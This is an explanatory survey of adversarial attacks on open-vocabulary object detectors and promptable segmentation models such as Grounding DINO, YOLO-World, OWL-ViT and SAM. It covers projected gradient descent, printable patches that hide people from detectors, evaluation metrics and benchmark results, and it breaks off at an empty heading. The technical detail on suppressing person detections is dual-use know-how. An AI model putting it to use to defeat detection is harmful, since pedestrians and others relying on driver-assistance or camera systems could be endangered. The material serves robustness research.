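# Adversarial attacks on open-vocabulary detectors and promptable segmentation models

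## What do these models do, and what counts as an attack?

Object detection means finding the objects in an image, drawing a box around each and naming it. Segmentation marks every pixel that belongs to an object. Robots, driver-assistance systems, security cameras and photo editors use both. For a long time, detectors could name only the kinds of object that their trainers had listed in advance. Since about 2021, researchers have built detectors that let the user supply the list in ordinary words, and since 2023 they have built segmentation models that outline whatever the user points at.

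Altered images can fool these models, as they can other neural networks. The right change to an image, sometimes too slight for a person to notice, can make a model miss an object, report one that is absent, or put a box in the wrong place. Open label sets add a new factor, because the attacker controls the image while the user picks the words. Whether this favours the attacker or the defender depends on how the models use the words.

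### From a fixed list to typed phrases

A closed-set detector has a label set fixed during training. A detector trained on COCO, a widely used image dataset with 80 categories, can detect only those 80. The network turns each candidate region of the image into a vector (a list of numbers) and has one learned weight vector for each class, so "person" is represented only by a row in a table of weights. The region's score for a class is the dot product of the two vectors, computed by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results.

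An open-vocabulary detector keeps the regions and replaces the rows. A second network, the text encoder, turns each phrase that the user types into a vector, and the dot product of the region's vector with the phrase's vector becomes the score, the region-text similarity. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Grounded Language-Image Pre-training*, made this exchange in an existing detector and got the same accuracy on COCO before and after. The rule for reporting an object is then short:

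report region *r* as phrase *t* when sim(*r*, *t*) ≥ γ

Here γ is a threshold that whoever runs the detector chooses. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Luo and Yuan, 2026) uses 0.3 for open-vocabulary detectors and 0.5 for closed-set ones, the usual values for each.

Suppose a user types "person", "dog" and "bicycle" and runs the detector on a street photograph. Three regions of the photograph might score as follows (the numbers are invented).

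| Region | "person" | "dog" | "bicycle" | Output at γ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.21 | person |
| Bicycle | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.55 | bicycle |
| Bush | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.02 | nothing |

To hide the cyclist, an attacker has to lower the 0.62 score to below 0.3 and do the same for every other region that covers the cyclist well. Making the detector label the bush a dog requires raising a score by only 0.06. But if the user had not typed "dog", the same altered bush would produce no detection, because the model would not compute a score for "dog". A user who added "cyclist" to the list would add a column of scores that the attacker may not have planned for.

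### Four open-vocabulary detectors

OWL-ViT, a Google model introduced in *Simple Open-Vocabulary Object Detection with Vision Transformers* (Minderer, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2022), takes an image and any number of separate text strings. It returns one box for each patch of the image that its encoder processes, at least 576 in total, with a probability that each string applies to that box. The model processes the text and the image separately until the final comparison, an arrangement known as late fusion. This takes so little computation that a user can search one image for thousands of phrases; the paper's main test used 1,203. The query can also be a picture of the wanted object, which helps with things that are hard to name, such as specialised machine parts.

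GLIP (Li et al.) takes an image and a single line of text containing all the object names, such as "person. bicycle. car." It returns boxes with a score for each word in the line. When a name has more than one word piece, as in "traffic light" or "toothbrush" (which the text encoder splits in two), GLIP averages their scores. GLIP uses early fusion, which means it mixes text and image in its last few encoding layers, before any scoring, so a region's vector already depends on what the user typed.

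Grounding DINO (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) also takes an image and one text of up to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). It returns boxes, each paired with a noun phrase from the text. The words influence several stages of the model, including the final scores and the choice of which parts of the image reach the later layers. The model starts from more than 10,000 positions in the image and keeps the 900 that best match any word in the text. Given a description of one object instead of a list, it returns only the box with the highest score.

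*YOLO-World* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2024) processes text earlier than the others. It builds on YOLO, a family of fast closed-set detectors, and its text encoder processes the user's phrases once, in advance. The resulting vectors can be stored in the detector's weights, after which the text encoder is no longer needed. The detector ran at 52 frames per second on one graphics processor. In use, YOLO-World behaves much like a closed-set detector whose list of classes was chosen before deployment, and anyone who obtains the deployed copy also gets the phrase vectors.

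Newer detectors make these categories less distinct. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) distinguishes text prompting, visual prompting and prompt-free use, and lists one real-time model, YOLOE, that supports all three.

### Segment Anything and its successors

The Segment Anything Model (SAM), from Meta, takes an image and a prompt, which can be one or more points, a box, or a rough mask. Text prompts were only a preliminary experiment. SAM returns up to three masks, because a click on a shirt may mean the shirt or the person wearing it. It estimates the quality of each mask but does not name the object in it. For each mask, SAM gives every pixel a value and includes the pixels whose value is above zero (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *Attack-SAM*). Zero is thus the threshold for pixels, as γ is for a detector's boxes.

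*Segment Anything* (Mintun, Ravi and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with a heavy image encoder and two lighter components. The image encoder runs once per image and produces an embedding, a grid of vectors that summarises what is where. The lighter components are a prompt encoder, which turns a click or box into vectors, and a mask decoder, which combines those vectors with the embedding. They run again for every prompt, taking about 50 milliseconds in a web browser. To outline everything in a picture, the researchers prompted the model with a grid of 32 × 32 points, or 1,024 prompts on one embedding. Because every prompt uses the same embedding, an attacker who corrupts it may not need to know where the user will click.

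*SAM 2* (Ravi, Gabeur and colleagues, 2024) extends the task to video and treats a still image as a video of one frame. A user places clicks, boxes or masks on any frame, and the model returns that object's outline on every frame, using a memory of earlier frames. Because objects can be hidden behind others, SAM 2 also has an output that predicts whether the object is visible on the current frame. SAM has no such output, and its design assumes that a click always refers to something.

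SAM 3 takes a short noun phrase, such as "yellow school bus", or example boxes that the user marks as right or wrong, and returns a mask and an identity for every matching object in an image or short video. It still accepts clicks, as earlier versions did, so it is both an open-vocabulary detector and a promptable segmentation model. The model multiplies each candidate's score by a presence score, its estimate of whether the named thing is in the image at all (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, *SAM 3*, 2025).

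### Adversarial examples and the budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. Finding one is an optimisation problem with a constraint. With *x* for the image, *y* for the correct output, δ for the change and *L* for the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets worse, the attacker solves:

maximise *L*(*x* + δ, *y*) over δ, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value *i*

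The perturbation budget ε caps the change to any one pixel. At the common setting of 8/255, a colour value on the 0 to 255 scale can change by at most 8 levels, or about 3% of the range, which people rarely notice.

By choosing the loss, the attacker chooses the failure. Liang and colleagues hid people from open-vocabulary detectors by pushing down the highest similarity between any region and the word "person". Zhang and colleagues erased SAM's masks by pushing the pixel values towards −10, a typical value for background. (An attacker who wants a quantity to fall simply minimises it, and the rest of the method stays the same.)

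An adversarial patch can change pixels to any value, but only inside one area, so it is plainly visible. An attacker can print a patch and wear it or stick it on something, whereas making a faint change to a whole image generally requires access to the picture after it is taken.

Attacks also differ in how many images one perturbation must work on. An image-specific attack computes a new δ for every picture. A universal attack optimises a single δ over a whole training set so that it works on many pictures. According to *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), image-specific attacks are generally stronger, but universal ones are the greater threat because the attacker can reuse them without going back to the target model. A patch on a shirt has to be universal, since the wearer cannot choose the scene. Liang and colleagues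 optimised each of their patches over 1,324 photographs.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attack uses the target model's own weights, which is plausible here because Meta released SAM under an open licence and most of the other models are public too. In a transfer attack, the attacker cannot inspect the target, so they build the attack on a similar model and hope that the two share a weakness. Optimising against several similar models at once makes success more likely. With promptable models, the attacker may not know the prompt either. A cross-prompt attack works whatever the user clicks or types.

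### Projected gradient descent

Most white-box attacks on these models use some form of projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the standard test. It goes like this:

1. Start from the clean image, usually with some random noise inside the budget.
2. Run the model and compute the gradient of the loss, which tells the attacker, for each pixel value, whether raising it a little would raise or lower the loss.
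3. Move every pixel value by a small fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that has left the allowed range of ±ε. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, each round computes

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ*L*))

Zhang and colleagues ran ten rounds against SAM with ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255. With these settings and no random noise, a pixel value that starts at 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128. If the gradient points upwards every time, the value reaches 128 after four rounds. The fifth round would raise it to 130, but the projection returns it to 128. The fast gradient sign method, which is older and weaker, takes a single step of size ε.

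Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They concluded that an attacker using only gradients is unlikely to do much better. But they tested classifiers of small images, and their finding may not fully carry over to detectors with hundreds of candidate boxes, where a weak result may mean only that the attacker chose a poor loss.

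### Three failures and how to measure them

An attack can cause a miss (no box or mask for a real object), a false detection (a box or mask for an absent object) or a mislocation (a box or mask in the wrong place). Nguyen and colleagues call the first two object vanishing and object fabrication. They also list miscategorisation, where the box is right but the name is wrong. This is a miss under the true name plus a false detection under another. An open-vocabulary detector can make this error only if the wrong name is in the label set.

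Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well a predicted box matches the true one. It divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover together. Suppose the true box is 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and the predicted box is the same size but 50 pixels too far right. They share 50 × 200 = 10,000 pixels and together cover 20,000 + 20,000 − 10,000 = 30,000, so the IoU is 0.33. The usual threshold is 0.5, so this prediction fails. A shift of 25 pixels would give an IoU of 0.6 and pass.

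For masks, the same calculation uses pixels, and mIoU is the mean over a test set. The meaning of mIoU depends on which masks a study compares. Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between SAM's mask on the clean image and its mask on the attacked one, so their mIoU is 1 before any attack and doesn't measure whether the clean mask was accurate.

Average precision (AP) scores a detector as a whole. For each class, an evaluator sorts the detector's boxes by score and goes down the list. At each point, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found so far. AP is the average precision across the levels of recall. Most authors use mAP for the mean of AP over classes, but Nguyen and colleagues use it for the mean over several IoU thresholds, so figures from different papers are not always comparable.

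An attack can lower a model's scores without changing AP, because AP depends on the order of the scores and not their size. For example, dividing every score by four would leave AP unchanged, but no box would clear a threshold of 0.3. Carion and colleagues make the same criticism of AP, and they count only predictions that score above 0.5 when testing SAM 3.

Attack success rate is the share of cases in which the attack produces the intended failure, so it depends heavily on which cases are counted. A plain grey square on someone's chest will sometimes defeat a detector just by covering part of the person. Liang and colleagues therefore first put a grey square of the same size as the patch on every test image, and count the patch's successes only among images where the model still found the person. For example, if a model finds the person in 90 of 100 images with the grey square, and in 45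 of those 90 with the adversarial patch, the conditional success rate is 50%. If it also misses the person in the other ten images with the patch, the failure rate across all 100 images is 55%. The extra five points come from including images where a grey square was enough to hide the person, not from the attacker's optimisation.

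## How often can a patch hide a person from an open-vocabulary detector?

A patch on the middle of the body stopped two versions of Grounding DINO from boxing a person correctly in more than half of the test photographs, and stopped YOLO-World in fewer than one in five. These figures come from the 2026 benchmark by Liang and colleagues, probably the most direct test so far of open-vocabulary detectors under white-box attack. It covers three closed-set detectors, three open-vocabulary detectors and five small vision-language models. Vision-language models answer typed requests about an image in words, and these five can include box coordinates in their answers.

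### How the test works

Liang and colleagues collected 1,655 photographs, each showing exactly one person, from COCO, PASCAL VOC (an older dataset of everyday scenes) and AdvT-Shirt-1K, whose subjects wear shirts with printed patterns meant to fool earlier detectors. Each of the newer models still found at least 95% of the people wearing these shirts. The researchers trained the patches on 1,324 photographs and kept 331 for testing. They also tested, but did not train, on 999 daytime street images with one person each from the Waymo Open Dataset, which contains recordings from moving cars.

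The patch is a square at the centre of the person's box, half as wide as the box's shorter side. If the box is 100 pixels wide and 300 high, the patch is 50 pixels on each side and covers about 8% of the box, so the head and limbs stay visible.

Each model got its own patch, which the researchers optimised over 500 passes through the training photographs with full access to the model's weights. They rotated the patch at random by up to 20 degrees and varied its brightness by up to 10%, so that it would not depend on one pose or one light. The quantity to minimise was:

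*L* = suppression + 0.01 × printability + 0.01 × smoothness

The printability term keeps the colours within what a printer can produce, and the smoothness term discourages sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. Their weights are small so that they cost the attack little. The suppression term depends on the kind of model:

- For a closed-set detector it is max *z*ₖ, the highest "person" confidence of any candidate box *k*.
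- For an open-vocabulary detector it is max sim(*r*ₖ, *t*), the highest region-text similarity between any region *r*ₖ and the word "person".
- For a vision-language model it is log *p*(*b* | *q*), the log-probability that the model, given the request *q*, writes the token *b* that opens a box.

The attack lowers the highest region score because the detector reports a person if even one region scores above the threshold. Each gradient step lowers whichever score is currently highest, so if another region overtakes the first, the next step lowers that region's score instead.

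The benchmark reports conditional success rates, which cover only images where the model still found the person behind a grey square. The square harms detection most in precise models, because a tightly drawn box can lose too much overlap when something covers the middle of the body, while a loose box keeps enough to count as a detection. Without this control, the most precise models would have looked the weakest.

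### Rates and kinds of failure

The researchers also sorted the failures by what the model returned. An omission is a miss, where the model returns no box. The other two kinds are mislocations. In a substitution, the box closely fits the patch, and in a displacement, it fits neither the patch nor the person. The table gives each kind as a percentage of the images on which the model passed the grey-square control. The three percentages add up to the total, apart from rounding.

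| Model | Total: test photos | Total: Waymo | Omission: test photos | Omission: Waymo | Substitution: test photos | Substitution: Waymo | Displacement: test photos | Displacement: Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s (closed-set) | 78.3 | 86.1 | 72.8 | 81.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.5 | 4.6 |
| YOLO26s (closed-set) | 65.3 | 38.7 | 62.2 | 31.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 7.6 |
| RT-DETRv2 (closed-set) | 61.9 | 80.4 | 53.5 | 61.2 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 8.4 | 18.7 |
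| YOLO-World | 18.2 | 25.3 | 15.6 | 22.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Grounding DINO Tiny | 63.6 | 62.1 | 49.4 | 8.8 | 3.4 | 16.6 | 10.8 | 36.7 |
| Grounding DINO Base | 54.9 | 40.2 | 29.9 | 1.4 | 10.7 | 18.0 | 14.3 | 20.9 |

On the test photographs, Grounding DINO Tiny did about as badly as the closed-set detectors, and Base did a little better. With at most 331 images, a rate near 60% has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so the ranking of Tiny, RT-DETRv2 and YOLO26s could be due to chance.

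YOLO-World failed to detect 2.5% of the people in the AdvT-Shirt-1K photographs, while YOLO11s and YOLO26s failed to detect any of them. YOLO-World's failure rate was higher on the other two datasets, at 25.6% on COCO and 15.0% on PASCAL VOC.

Liang and colleagues do not explain why YOLO-World resists the patches so well. A badly chosen loss is an unlikely reason, since the same loss worked on Grounding DINO. Size may play some part, because YOLO-World has 76 million parameters and YOLO11s has 9.5 million. But Grounding DINO Tiny has 172 million and did no better than the closed-set models. Matching regions to text can't be the whole reason, since Grounding DINO does that too.

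The results for the vision-language models suggest that a patch hides a person more often when it can remove a box by lowering one score. Two of the models, InternVL3-2B and PaliGemma 2-3B, open every box with a particular token. A patch that made this token unlikely removed the whole box, and the two models failed on 57.7% and 55.2% of images. The other three write coordinates as ordinary text and nearly always write something. They failed on 9.2%, 14.3% and 20.1% of images, almost always by putting the box in the wrong place. A detector is more like the first two models because it outputs a box only if one score clears a threshold. The three models that write coordinates as text might fail more often against a patch designed to move their boxes, which the researchers did not try.

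### Wrong boxes on the street

Grounding DINO Tiny failed about as often on the Waymo street images as on the test photographs. But it returned a wrong box in 86% of its failures on the street images, whereas 78% of its failures on the photographs came from returning nothing. Grounding DINO Base returned nothing on 1.4% of the street images and a wrong box on about 39%. YOLO-World and the closed-set detectors still failed mostly by returning nothing.

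The paper gives no cause for this shift. Perhaps a patch fits its training photographs well enough to push every region below the threshold there, but leaves a few regions above it in unfamiliar scenes, and those regions may not frame the person well. Liang and colleagues do offer a reason for boxes on the patch itself, which they say arise in models where neither a threshold nor an opening token can suppress a box. That doesn't fit Grounding DINO, which they ran with a threshold of 0.3.

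They consider wrong boxes potentially more dangerous than missing ones. The software that plans a robot's or car's path receives a box that has passed the threshold and looks normal. If the box covers only the patch, anything the planner calculates from the box's size will also be wrong. In the example above, a planner that judges distance by height would measure 50 pixels instead of 300 and place the person six times too far away.

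An omission is easier to notice, but only if the system has other evidence of a person, such as a detection in the previous frame. Otherwise, an empty output is the same as the output for an empty road. Some displaced boxes are nearly right. A box around the legs that covers the lower 45% of the true box has an IoU of 0.45 and counts as a failure, though a car would probably still brake for it. The benchmark counts a box around a lamp post as the same kind of failure, so the share of dangerous failures is smaller than the share of wrong boxes, by an unknown amount.

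### How much depends on the threshold

The detectors' rates so far use the usual thresholds, 0.5 for closed-set models and 0.3 for open-vocabulary ones, but practice varies. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025), a test with artificial objects inserted into road images, shows Grounding DINO's detections at 0.1. In an appendix, Liang and colleagues repeated their measurements at several thresholds. These are the conditional success rates, in per cent, on the test photographs:

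| Threshold | YOLO11s | YOLO26s | RT-DETRv2 | YOLO-World | Grounding DINO Tiny | Grounding DINO Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67.2 | 40.7 | 34.7 | 11.1 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| 0.2 | – | – | – | 16.8 | 29.3 | 22.5 |
| 0.25 | 73.1 | 56.7 | 49.8 | – | – | – |
| 0.3 | – | – | – | 18.2 | 63.6 | 54.9 |
| 0.4 | – | – | – | 23.1 | 81.2 | 77.4 |
| 0.5 | 78.3 | 65.3 | 61.9 | – | – | – |
| 0.7 | 83.8 | 67.9 | 68.6 | – | – | – |

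At a confidence threshold of 0.1, the patches that hid people from Grounding DINO more than half the time succeed in about one case in 25. Grounding DINO is the most robust detector in the table at this threshold, ahead even of YOLO-World. At 0.4, it misses the person about four times in five. The patch evidently lowers the person's score to between 0.1 and 0.4 in most images. With YOLO11s, the patch lowers the score below 0.1 in two images out of three.

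A user can't necessarily defeat the patches by setting the threshold to 0.1. The benchmark counts a person as detected if any box fits them and ignores false detections, so lowering the threshold can't hurt a detector's result. In practice, though, many of the extra boxes would contain no person. A score of 0.1 may also mean different things in different models. A fairer comparison would set each detector's threshold to produce the same number of false detections on unaltered images, then apply the patches. Liang and colleagues did not do this, and until someone does, I would not rank Grounding DINO against the closed-set detectors. YOLO-World's advantage over the closed-set detectors is better supported, because it fails less often at every threshold in the table.

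### What else the comparison leaves out

The researchers designed the benchmark's patches to be printable, but tested them only by pasting them into image files. They also tested only white-box attacks, so the results don't show how well a patch would work against a model whose weights the attacker doesn't have. Patch size seems to matter less when comparing models. As the researchers increased the patch's side from a quarter of the person's shorter side to its full length, attack success generally rose, but the models stayed in roughly the same order.

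The street images raise a separate problem, because each model's rate covers only the people it could find behind the grey square. Before any attack, the two Grounding DINO models found about 90% of the Waymo pedestrians, compared with 66% to 76% for the closed-set detectors, so Grounding DINO's street rate probably includes harder images, such as those with small or distant people.

The test is narrowest in its vocabulary. The only target was a person, a class that the closed-set detectors also know, and the only query was "person", so an open-vocabulary detector works here as a detector with one class. The user of a real system might also list "pedestrian" or "man", and the benchmark does not test whether the patch would still work then. Liang and colleagues did reword the request to the vision-language models while keeping each patch fixed. One rewording raised MiniCPM-V 4.6's failure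 rate from 9.2% to 42.7%, while three rewordings cut LFM2.5-VL-3B's from 14.3% to between 1.3% and 2.3%, so wording can help either the attacker or the defender, at least in models of that kind.

### Changes to the whole image

An attacker who can edit the picture file is not limited to a patch. Yahn, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, spread a faint change over the entire image, with a budget of about 8/255 and ten steps. Their attention-focused offensive gradient attack (AFOG) is a form of PGD with an extra map that learns where in the image changes do the most harm:

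*x*′ = Π(*x* + *A* ⊙ *P*)

Here *P* is the perturbation, *A* holds a weight for each pixel value, ⊙ multiplies the two entry by entry, and Π is the projection back into the budget. *A* starts at 1 everywhere. Each step updates both *A* and *P* along the gradient, so pixels that strongly affect the loss change more. The loss grows as the model's boxes and names move away from those it gave for the clean image, so the attacker needs no human labels.

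Yahn and colleagues used an attack called AFOG on twelve detection transformers, which are detectors built around attention, a mechanism that lets every part of an image influence every other part. On COCO, the mAP of the smallest model (DETR with a ResNet-50 image encoder) fell from 42.1 to 4.1. EVA, with over a billion parameters, fell from 62.1 to 12.2, so size gave little protection. The most accurate model, DETA, fell from 62.9 to 25.6. A variant of the attack designed only to make objects vanish left all twelve at 5.1 or lower. AFOG's learned map improved the attack by 15% on average over the same method without it, which suggests that ordinary PGD accounts for most of the attack's effect. When AFOG failed, it was most often on the main subject of the picture, such as a person.

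None of the twelve models takes text, and they all detect COCO's fixed list of 80 classes. DINO is the closed-set detector that Grounding DINO was built from. EVA's image encoder learned from features that link pictures with text, but the detector built on it has a fixed list. A version of DINO with a large Swin image encoder fell from 56.8 to 7.3, so the design that Grounding DINO inherited is vulnerable to white-box attacks. The AFOG results don't show whether the added text layers make it more or less vulnerable.

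These mAP figures also can't be compared with the patch rates, because mAP measures accuracy over 80 classes, including the false detections that an attack creates, while the patch rates measure how often a single person goes undetected. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) say in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* that work on detectors uses such different datasets, metrics and perturbation limits that a thorough comparison is nearly impossible.

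### Direct evidence on GLIP and OWL-ViT

The one direct white-box result for GLIP comes from a survey by Nguyen and colleagues, who attacked seven detectors on 500 COCO images at a budget of 10/255. GLIP lost 14.85% of its mAP, the second smallest loss after DETR's 8.01%, while a small version of YOLOv3 lost 43.38%. GLIP's small loss may be due more to a weak attack than to the model's robustness. The attack was designed to transfer between models, and Nguyen and colleagues ran it for ten steps. DETR with the same kind of encoder lost about 90% of its mAP under AFOG, which used a smaller budget and the same number of steps.

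There is even less direct evidence on OWL-ViT and its successor, OWLv2. Liang and colleagues, Yahn and colleagues, and Nguyen and colleagues did not attack either model. The closest test is in *Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors* (Chhipa, De and colleagues, 2024), which ran OWL-ViT, YOLO-World and Grounding DINO on COCO photographs with altered backgrounds. One group of those images had adversarial backgrounds, but Chhipa and colleagues used them ready-made and optimised nothing against the three detectors, so this was not a white-box attack.

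There is no obvious technical obstacle to attacking OWL-ViT directly, because its weights are public and an attacker could minimise the same highest region-text similarity that Liang and colleagues used against Grounding DINO. Without a direct test, there is no good basis for calling OWL-ViT safer or weaker than the others.

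## Do free-text labels make a detector easier or harder to fool?

In ordinary use, people choose their own labels and may list dozens of them, unlike in the benchmark by Liang and colleagues. This changes the problem for both attackers and defenders.

Free-text labels could make a detector easier to fool. Two words for the same object rarely get the same score, so a user may type one that leaves the object just above the detection threshold, where a slight change to the image will hide it. A long label set also includes more wrong labels that the detector could assign. If someone other than the user writes the prompt, that person can cause errors without changing the image. And if the model compares every phrase with a single representation of the image, damage to that representation affects every phrase.

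Free-text labels could also help the defender. An attacker who designs a patch in advance may not know what the user will type, and the user can rephrase the query or try "vehicle" when "truck" finds nothing.

### Where the words meet the image

How much an attacker loses by not knowing the prompt depends on how early the model mixes text with the image. In OWL-ViT, which uses late fusion, a region's vector *r* comes from the image alone. Suppose the attacker trains on a phrase with text vector *t*, and the user types a different phrase with vector *u*. Scale both text vectors to length 1, and let *c* be their dot product, which is close to 1 for near-synonyms. Then *u* splits into a part along *t* and a part at right angles to it:

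*u* = *c* · *t* + √(1 − *c*²) · *w*

Here *w* has length 1 and is at right angles to *t*. If the attack changes the region's vector by *d*, the similarity to the user's phrase changes by

*d* · *u* = *c* (*d* · *t*) + √(1 − *c*²) (*d* · *w*)

The first term is the drop the attacker trained for, multiplied by *c*. With *c* = 0.9 and a drop of 4, it lowers the score for the user's phrase by 3.6, even though the attacker never considered that phrase. The second term is a side effect that can raise or lower the score. It is probably small, because these vectors have hundreds of entries and an unplanned change will seldom point far along any one direction. An attack on late fusion should therefore work nearly as well when the attacker doesn't know the user's exact word, as long as that word means nearly the same thing as the attacker's. The attacker can even do without phrases and push every region's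 vector away from its normal value.

Querying OWL-ViT again with different labels takes little compute, but the model reuses the same image vectors and boxes, so the new labels can only rescore regions that the attack has already damaged.

Grounding DINO uses early fusion. Its image encoder and text encoder first work separately, and each of the three later stages uses both the image and the text (Raj and Arora, 2026, *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning*). If the user types "pedestrian" instead of "person", both sides of the dot product change, and the candidate positions and boxes may change too. The equation above no longer holds, and an attacker cannot work out what a patch will do under words they have not tried.

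The other labels in the list can also affect a label's score, because the model reads them all as one text. Liu and colleagues stop unrelated names from influencing one another inside the text encoder, but the image features still draw on all of them, so adding "bicycle" could shift the score for "person". A defender who queries the same image again with a different list therefore gets a partly new result, but has to rerun most of the model.

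The protection is only partial, because Grounding DINO's image encoder processes the image before the model uses any text. A perturbation that corrupts the encoder's output harms every query in both designs. Liang and colleagues' patches lower the final similarity to "person", so they depend more on that word than an attack on the encoder would.

### One region and three labels

The effect of extra labels also depends on how a model turns similarities into scores. Take a region that shows a truck, with the labels "truck", "vehicle" and "bus", and an attack that lowers only the similarity to "truck". (All the numbers here are invented.)

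Some detectors score each label independently by passing its raw similarity *s* through the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which gives a number between 0 and 1. Others use a softmax, which divides eˢ for each label by the sum of eˢ over all labels. The scores then add up to 1, so raising one label's similarity lowers the other labels' scores.

| Label | Raw similarity, before → after | Independent score | Score under competition |
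|---|---|---|---|
| "truck" | 1.0 → −3.0 | 0.73 → 0.05 | 0.69 → 0.04 |
| "vehicle" | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.25 → 0.79 |
| "bus" | −1.5 → −1.5 | 0.18 → 0.18 | 0.06 → 0.18 |

With a threshold of 0.3, both detectors report a vehicle after the attack, so the user keeps the box but loses the more specific name. When labels compete, the score for "vehicle" triples even though the attack did not directly change it.

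If "vehicle" is removed from the list, the independent detector reports nothing, which is a miss. Under competition, "bus" rises from 0.08 to 0.82, and the detector confidently calls the truck a bus. To prevent this, a detector can include an entry for "none of these". *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) tested seven open-vocabulary detectors and found that most already had one, typically a vector of zeros. Such a vector has a similarity of 0 to everything, so in this example it takes the place of "vehicle" and scores 0.79, and the detector treats the truck as background.

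A real attack would seldom lower only one similarity. Suppose the text vectors for "vehicle" and "bus" have dot products of 0.8 and 0.7 with the one for "truck". By the first term of the equation, their raw similarities fall by 3.2 and 2.8, to −3.2 and −4.3. Every independent score is then below 0.05, so the detector misses the truck under all three labels. Competition without a background entry depends only on the differences between labels, so "truck" still leads with 0.48 and the detector still reports it. If there is a background entry, the detector misses the truck under competition as well. Extra labels therefore help against an attack aimed at a single word, but much less against one that moves the region away from all the related words.

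OWL-ViT and Grounding DINO both score each label independently of the others. Grounding DINO gives a box the highest score that any single token of the text reaches (Lin, Xiu and Gorlatova, 2026, *User Prompting Strategies and Prompt Enhancement Methods for Open-Set Object Detection*). For the query "school bus", a box can pass if only "bus" scores high enough. An attacker must therefore lower the scores of both words to hide a school bus, but needs to raise only one of them to create a false detection. GLIP averages token scores, so an attacker could hide an object by lowering the score of one token in its name far enough.

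### How much wording matters without an attacker

Detectors are sensitive to wording even without an attack. In *LexiDet-OVD*, Thakur and Singhal (2026) measured this by changing only the words while keeping the images, true boxes and model fixed. They took 30 kinds of object from COCO and 30 from LVIS, a dataset with 1,203 categories, and collected several equivalent wordings for each, such as "bicycle", "bike", "bicycles" and "a photo of a bicycle". They used 193 wordings with 800 COCO test images and 120 with 1,000 LVIS images. Each detector searched for an object only in images that contained it.

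AP is calculated for each wording, counting a box as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5. The gap is the AP of the best wording minus that of the worst, averaged over the 30 kinds of object. The last column shows how well the boxes agreed when two wordings both found the same object.

| Detector | Fusion | Mean AP, COCO | Gap, COCO | Gap, LVIS | IoU between wordings, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
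| Grounding DINO Tiny | early | 75.2 | 23.4 | 29.9 | 91.1% |
| YOLO-World-v2 | early | 75.8 | 6.6 | 13.0 | 95.4% |
| OWL-ViT | late | 62.6 | 19.8 | 12.2 | 99.0% |
| OWLv2 | late | 78.7 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 99.7% |

The last column fits the account of fusion above. In the two late-fusion models, rewording the label changes the box's score but barely moves the box. Grounding DINO's boxes move more. In one photograph, OWL-ViT drew the same box around a person at a food truck for both "person" and "human", but scored it 0.199 for "person" and 0.087 for "human". At a threshold of 0.10, it would detect the person only with the label "person".

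Late fusion does not make the scores stable, though. OWLv2 is a scaled-up version of OWL-ViT with the same basic design, but its gap on COCO is about a quarter of OWL-ViT's. Training probably matters more here than when the model combines text and image.

Some of these gaps look larger than what a typical user would face, because the gap between the best and worst wording grows with the number tried, and COCO classes had more than six each. When Thakur and Singhal drew two wordings per class at random, the COCO gaps shrank to 9.5 points for Grounding DINO, 7.7 for OWL-ViT, 2.7 for YOLO-World-v2 and 1.9 for OWLv2. It is also unclear whether all the wordings were equivalent to the plain names, since the two people who judged this agreed no more often than chance would predict. Keeping only the wordings that both accepted as equivalent and natural cuts OWL-ViT's COCO gap from 19.8 to 7.7 points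 but leaves Grounding DINO's almost unchanged at 22.4. Grounding DINO's sensitivity to wording is therefore better established than OWL-ViT's.

The gap is also large for objects that matter on a street. Grounding DINO's gap was 47.4 points for cars and 38.4 for people, who appeared in 481 of the images. Sometimes the form of the phrase causes the gap, not the noun. On LVIS, Grounding DINO averaged 62.3 with the plain name and 35.5 with "a photo of a" in front of it. OWL-ViT did slightly better with that phrase than with the plain name, and worse with plurals.

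People don't always name objects as plainly as benchmarks do. Lin and colleagues had GPT-5 write requests for objects in 264 augmented-reality images. With ordinary descriptions, the mean overlap between Grounding DINO's best box and the true one was 86.9%. It fell to 59.5% with very detailed descriptions and to 35.8% with indirect ones, such as "the device I slide around to move the cursor" for a computer mouse. The real-time detector YOLOE fell from 63.1% to 9.6% on the indirect requests. When a vision-language model first rewrote the indirect requests as plain category names, Grounding DINO reached 91.0%.

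No one tried to fool the model in these tests, and a large gap between wordings is not in itself a successful attack. A user who types a bad phrase can often see that the result is poor and try another. But wording affects how easy an attack is. For objects that Grounding DINO found under several wordings, the average variance in the score corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.13. If wording still shifts scores that much on a patched image, one noun could restore the detection of a person whose score the patches of Liang and colleagues had pushed just below the threshold, and another could hide a person whose score they had lowered but left above it.

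### Broader names and longer lists

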